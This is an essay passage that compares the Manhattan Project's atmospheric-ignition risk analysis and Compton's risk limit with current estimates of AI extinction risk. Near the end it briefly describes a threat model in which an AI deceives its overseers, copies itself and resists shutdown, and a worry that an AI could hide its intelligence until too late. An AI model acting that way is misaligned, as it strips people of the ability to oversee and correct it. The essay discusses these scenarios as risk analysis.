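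A closer example is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos expected 4 to 8 megatons, but its yield was 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6, the intended fuel, and the rest was lithium-7. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the designers' model left out the reactions of lithium-7. Neutrons from the explosion broke up the lithium-7 and produced more fuel. The same omission made the prediction for Castle Romeo, a later test in the series, too low by a factor of three. That bomb yielded 11 megatons.

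Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation. The Bravo designers understood the theory, but their model omitted a reaction that supplied most of the energy. LA-602 was open to the same kind of error and acknowledged this in its closing caveats. Using pessimistic numbers does not protect against a reaction that is missing from the model.

The comparison is limited, though, because the Bravo team was trying to predict a yield accurately, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were deliberately exaggerating the danger. The Bravo yield was between two and four times the prediction. An error of that size in the energy gained would eliminate LA-602's smallest safety factor, 1.6, but make little difference to a bomb that was too small by a factor of a hundred million. Yields had also been misjudged before Bravo. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*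 (2016), the chemist George Kistiakowsky expected about one kiloton at Trinity and stood on an earth mound five miles away instead of using the dugout. The explosion was nearly twenty times as large as he expected.

An error in one model is less likely to make a conclusion wrong when a second, independent argument supports it. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), the Livermore director's reply to Dudley's article, gives three arguments against ignition. First, his staff simulated a 375-megaton explosion, thirty years too late to inform the Trinity test, and assumed that nitrogen nuclei react five times as readily as their size suggests. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Second, burning all the nitrogen in a volume of air would heat the air and its radiation to only about 17 million degrees, far too cool to keep nitrogen burning.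 Third, stars contain nitrogen at high temperatures for billions of years without any sign of the unusually large cross sections that ignition would require. A mistake in the simulation would probably not affect the other two arguments.

### How small is small enough?

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so at Compton's limit of three in a million, the expected number of deaths was about 7,000, the figure AI Impacts gives. This is an average over many imagined repetitions of the test. In any one test, either everyone or no one would die from ignition. Horgan's version of the odds gives about 770 expected deaths, and Tegmark's gives 69,000.

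Whether 7,000 expected deaths is too many depends partly on what taking the risk achieves. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people in six years, or some 27,000 a day, so by this count a test that shortened it by one day was worth the risk. Compton, in Buck's telling, was weighing the danger against a Nazi victory. That was a real prospect when he and Oppenheimer talked at the lake in 1942, and the limit made sense then. It was harder to justify by the time of the Trinity test, ten weeks after Germany had surrendered.

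Kent argues for far stricter limits. Applied to six billion people, the CERN group's bound for the collider allows up to 120 expected deaths, and he thinks no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. He accepts that a project's benefits can justify a risk, but then its supporters have to make that case instead of calling the risk negligible. He takes his own limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which treat a risk of killing about five people as unacceptable if it exceeds one in a million per year. Scaled up to the whole population, that limit becomes roughly one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year. Compton's limit is three billion times higher, although it was for a single wartime test and Kent's is an annual limit for peacetime.

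Counting future generations lowers the limit again. If ten billion people at a time live for a century each until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, extinction now would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the number living at any one time, so Kent's limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. AI Impacts cites estimates of between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁴ future people. At Compton's three-in-a-million chance, the expected loss would be between 30 million and 3 × 10⁴⁸ lives. That range is too wide to help much in deciding whether to test a bomb, because the result depends almost entirely on guesses about the far future.

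Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the risk bound by the world's population. Kent dismisses this a little too quickly as a failure to understand elementary risk analysis. If even a tiny probability counts once the stakes are high enough, anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome can veto almost anything. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the principle that the worse an outcome is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He concedes that the objection is reasonable, and says that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of ending the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't settle the case of ignition,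 for which Teller had proposed a definite mechanism.

Model error makes Kent's limits hard to apply. If a safety argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, meeting a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ requires showing that a flaw would lead to catastrophe in less than one in a trillion cases. It is hard to imagine a report showing this. Kent anticipates the objection that such limits would stop science, and replies that more theory and cautious preliminary experiments could greatly reduce the bounds on the risk. He is probably right about colliders, though the bounds may not fall as far as 10⁻¹⁵.

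Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, which would accept any artificial extinction risk below the natural risk from asteroids, around 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent is not persuaded, because he thinks an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. Compton's limit is about 3,000 times too high to meet even this looser standard.

Kent's most practical proposal is to agree on acceptable limits well before an experiment, and to include experts with no stake in it. If Buck's account is right, Compton at least set a limit in advance, and AI Impacts found no other documented attempt to do so on the Manhattan Project. But he set it in secret, and the physicists who checked the danger were also building the bomb.

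## The argument from Trinity to AI

Many of the people who estimate the odds of extinction from AI are also building the technology, which is one reason the wartime story appeals to both them and their critics. Nolan drew the comparison himself in 2023, when he said that some AI scientists were having an "Oppenheimer moment". Gardels's *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI* opens with this remark.

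### Who uses the scene

Few writers on AI cite the bunker exchange itself. One exception is *Oppenheimer Made Me Realize We Can't Stop ChatGPT AI From Becoming Sentient*, a BGR column written while the film was in cinemas. The columnist thought of ChatGPT while watching Oppenheimer admit to Groves that the risk was not zero. The column argues that the only way the physicists could prove the world would survive was to set off the bomb, and they went ahead. It predicts that AI researchers will do the same and adds that they should.

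The physicist Mano Singham also discusses the exchange, in *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI*, but he misremembers it. In his version, Oppenheimer tells Groves that Compton's calculations put the risk below three in a million. Neither Compton nor his number comes up in the scene. Singham does notice that the *Guardian* got the number wrong.

Other commentators draw on different parts of the film. Founding Fuel's *Oppenheimer's Lesson for the Age of AI* starts from the closing conversation with Einstein. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) starts from President Truman's contempt for Oppenheimer's guilt and asks who should control AI. He imagines a private company that owns the bomb, has written a memo about igniting the atmosphere, and will not let the government use the weapon freely. His target is the AI company Anthropic, which was then in a dispute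 with the US government over military uses of its models.

A larger group of sources cites only the history. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, from 2023, opens with Fermi's wager and adds that Bethe had found igniting the atmosphere almost certainly impossible. In December 2023, AI Impacts compared Compton's limit with estimates of AI risk. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Max Tegmark said in May 2025 that he had found a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He urged companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of such a system, before releasing one. CryptoSlate's *'People deserve to know this threat is coming'* compares odds of 10–25% for AI with one in three million for the bomb, repeating the familiar mistake.

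In July 2026 Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, used the story in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed it. Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and ran the test anyway (quoted in Deseret News, 2026). Zhao fears that rival countries will take similar risks with AI.

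Tegmark therefore presents the physicists as a model of care, while Zhao treats them as a warning. The record fits Tegmark's version better, because the physicists did the calculations before the test and did not expect ignition. (The gas they worried about was nitrogen, not oxygen.) But Tegmark credits Compton with a calculated probability that almost certainly never existed.

### The argument step by step

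Most of these writers leave the argument half stated. Set out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. The makers of the bomb would have stopped if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above some tiny limit.
2. AI developers put the chance of human extinction thousands of times higher than that limit.
3. The two numbers are comparable.
4. The two decisions are comparable.
5. So AI developers should stop, or first show that the risk is tiny.

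An estimate of 10% for AI is about 33,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million. Compton could have approved some 35,000 tests, each exactly at his limit, before the combined chance of catastrophe reached 10%. His limit applied to a single test, while estimates for AI usually cover a decade or more. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05% a year, which is still about 3,500 times the limit.

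### Would they have stopped?

The first premise depends on one conversation, which Pearl Buck reported fourteen years after Trinity. Nobody had to act on the limit, because the physicists concluded that ignition would not happen. A strict limit is easy to name after a test has gone well. It is hard to know what Compton, Oppenheimer or Groves would have done if Bethe had reported a 1% risk in 1942, when the Germans might have been ahead.

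The argument can be made without Compton's limit, though. If his limit were a thousand times higher, at 0.3%, an estimate of 10% would still be 33 times too high. AI Impacts found few scientists who had named a limit for any project. The physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider in 1999 first called their bounds on the risk "a comfortable margin of error", then dropped the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. The highest limit that AI Impacts found was 2%, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which was lower than the 5–10% that the median AI researcher gave in a survey at the time. The premise is stronger as a claim about what risk anyone has been willing to defend than about what the Manhattan Project would have done.

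### The current estimates

Extinction odds became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him publicly. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

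Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of the field, has put the risk at 10–20%, and Semafor reported that he told the BBC 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Elon Musk has said up to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* includes views at both extremes. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, is listed at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no figure but thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) only that the risk is "not zero" and said anything more would be guessing.

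The second premise is therefore true of some prominent developers, while others reject the estimates or decline to give one. The premise doesn't depend entirely on people who are alarmed about AI. An earlier study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters with strong records of predicting world events, gave 0.12%, which is still 400 times Compton's limit. Since the organisers chose people for their disagreement, neither figure shows what experts in general think.

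### Can a guess be compared with a limit?

The comparison is reasonable in form, because a person deciding whether to go ahead has to compare the estimated risk with a limit. Its weakness is the quality of the estimate for AI. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and a reader commenting on Singham's review asked, "What are you even measuring?" Konopinski could compare energy gained with energy lost, but AI Impacts points out that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating extinction risk and no experience of an intelligence more capable than all humans.

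The estimates don't all refer to the same outcome, either. "Doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of control. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses the standard definition of risk as the probability of a hazard, times the value exposed to it, times the vulnerability of what is exposed. People who warn of extinction can say what is exposed, which is every human life from some date onward. Benthall objects that "AI" is far too vague to count as a hazard. Bethe could check Teller's hazard because it involved a known kind of nucleus and a definite reaction.

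Some critics dismiss the numbers altogether. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. If he is right, their employees are giving odds on a technology that will not exist. But it is hard to be confident in his claim after a year in which, Axios reports, AI made large advances in autonomy, hacking and speeding up AI research.

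Vice's *The People Building AI with 'Existential Risk' Are Really Not Getting 'Oppenheimer'* argued in 2023 that AI executives profit when investors and politicians liken their products to nuclear weapons. The article also called ChatGPT a "word calculator", a description that now looks dated. But the suspicion about motives has persisted, and many people took Hubinger's warning for marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not make the risk small.

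People who favour caution also start from the lack of a method for calculating the risk, which means nobody can show that it is below three in a million. If a reader thinks there is a 99% chance that the estimates are worthless and the true risk is zero, and a 1% chance that the risk is about 10%, the reader's own estimate is 0.1%, more than 300 times Compton's limit. To get under the limit, the reader would have to put the chance that 10% is right at less than one in 33,000. Newport might accept odds that low, but someone who merely finds the estimates flimsy probably shouldn't.

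This reasoning avoids Pascal's mugging only if there is a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen. The usual story is that a capable system deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and several colleagues, whom Gardels quotes, call extinction by such a system "extremely unlikely" because the system would run into physical limits and researchers would have many chances to intervene. So the dispute is over how plausible the mechanism is, and Compton's number is not evidence about that.

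P(doom) is perhaps most like the odds of igniting the atmosphere as they stood in the summer of 1942, before Bethe had finished his calculation. Anyone asked for those odds then could only have guessed. Oppenheimer and Compton still took the question seriously, and the test was three years away. A guess was enough to justify investigating, though it would have been a poor basis for a final decision either way.

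### One test and many rivals

The physicists at Trinity worked for a single organisation, which could have called off the test. An AI company can stop only its own work. "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledges that competition prevents any one laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that everyone may be safer if all the laboratories slow down, but one that slows down alone risks losing to the rest. A developer could believe in a 10% risk and still think that quitting would change very little.

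Compton faced a race too, at least in 1942, and by Buck's account he still had a limit on the risk he would accept. But a proof that bombs ignite the air would have given German physicists the same reason to stop, since nobody stood to gain from burning the atmosphere. AI companies disagree about whether the danger is real, and they can make a lot of money before any catastrophe. Tegmark hopes that if several companies agreed on a Compton constant, it would create the "political will" for global safety rules, but they would first have to agree on how to calculate it.

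Another difference is that Trinity took place at a fixed time, while developers build AI in steps, each model more capable than the last. The BGR columnist doubts there will ever be a moment when one person warns another that switching on a system could end humanity. Researchers can learn from the weaker systems, but the risks of each step add up. A thousand steps, each at Compton's limit, would carry a total risk of about 0.3%. The contrast with Trinity is limited, though, because nuclear testing also went in steps, and the question of ignition came back as the bombs grew.

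The expected benefits are harder to dismiss. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written in 2023 while he was working on safety at OpenAI, Aaronson says his "Faust parameter" "might be as high as 0.02". This is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook it for his estimate of the danger, so he gave that separately. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at about the same or higher. He favoured continuing, with extreme caution.

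Aaronson's limit is more than 6,000 times Compton's, and Hubinger's estimate is at least five times higher than Aaronson's limit. Part of Aaronson's reasoning does not apply to Trinity. He thought that nuclear war, climate change and other dangers already made an existential catastrophe this century much more likely than 2%. If AI removed more of that risk than it added, refusing to build it would be more dangerous than building it. A Nazi victory would have been terrible, but it would not have ended the human species, so Compton had less reason to accept any risk of extinction. However, this defence of AI depends on an estimate of how much danger AI would remove, which is no easier to calculate than p(doom).

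People who accept a risk of extinction also accept it for everyone else. Aaronson was stating a personal preference, but by AI Impacts' count, a 2% chance of extinction means about 160 million expected deaths among people who had no say. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, a talk given before a private screening attended by many AI workers, Nielsen (2023) describes meeting a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of extinction from AI at about 50%. Asked why they still worked there, the person replied, "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". The physicists did not consult the public either, though they were working for an elected government at war.

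In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport thinks that developers who mean what they say should stop racing. He also thinks they are wrong about superintelligence. The two views are consistent, because someone who sincerely expects to endanger everyone has a reason to stop even if the expectation is mistaken.

Biologists once paused some of their research rather than stopping for good or carrying on. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Like AI researchers now, the biologists had no theory good enough to calculate the danger. According to AI Impacts, they kept to the pause, and a conference at Asilomar in 1975 allowed most of the work to resume under strict guidelines. Berg later said that they had overestimated the risks but had been right to be cautious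 when they had no data. In some ways this is a better precedent for AI than Trinity, although the biologists were not worried about extinction and had much less money at stake.

### Other lessons from the same story

A reader could also take the episode as reassurance, since a few physicists had a frightening idea, did the calculations and found that it was wrong. *On AI Doom*, an essay from May 2026, fairly summarizes what happened when it says the scientists calculated that ignition would not happen and "mostly stopped worrying about it". But the essay does not treat this as reassuring, because among past scares only nuclear weapons resemble AI in how long serious experts have feared them, and the world has needed decades of diplomacy to avoid nuclear war. Nobody has yet worked out which quantities to calculate for AI, as the physicists had for ignition.

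A second lesson is that no technology has a risk of exactly zero. Singham draws this from Oppenheimer's remark about theory, and Berg remembered that his committee believed there was "little or no risk" but that nobody could say it was zero. This is correct as a point about science but much less useful for making decisions, because "not zero" covers both one in a billion and one in ten. Even if Groves was unreasonable to want zero from theory, it doesn't follow that he should have accepted 10%.

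The BGR columnist's lesson, that we can only find out by trying, fits the film better than the history, because the physicists did not need the explosion to settle whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The lesson may be truer of AI, where theory gives so little guidance. But the columnist also worries that an AI could hide its intelligence until it was too late to shut it down, in which case we might not find out in time.
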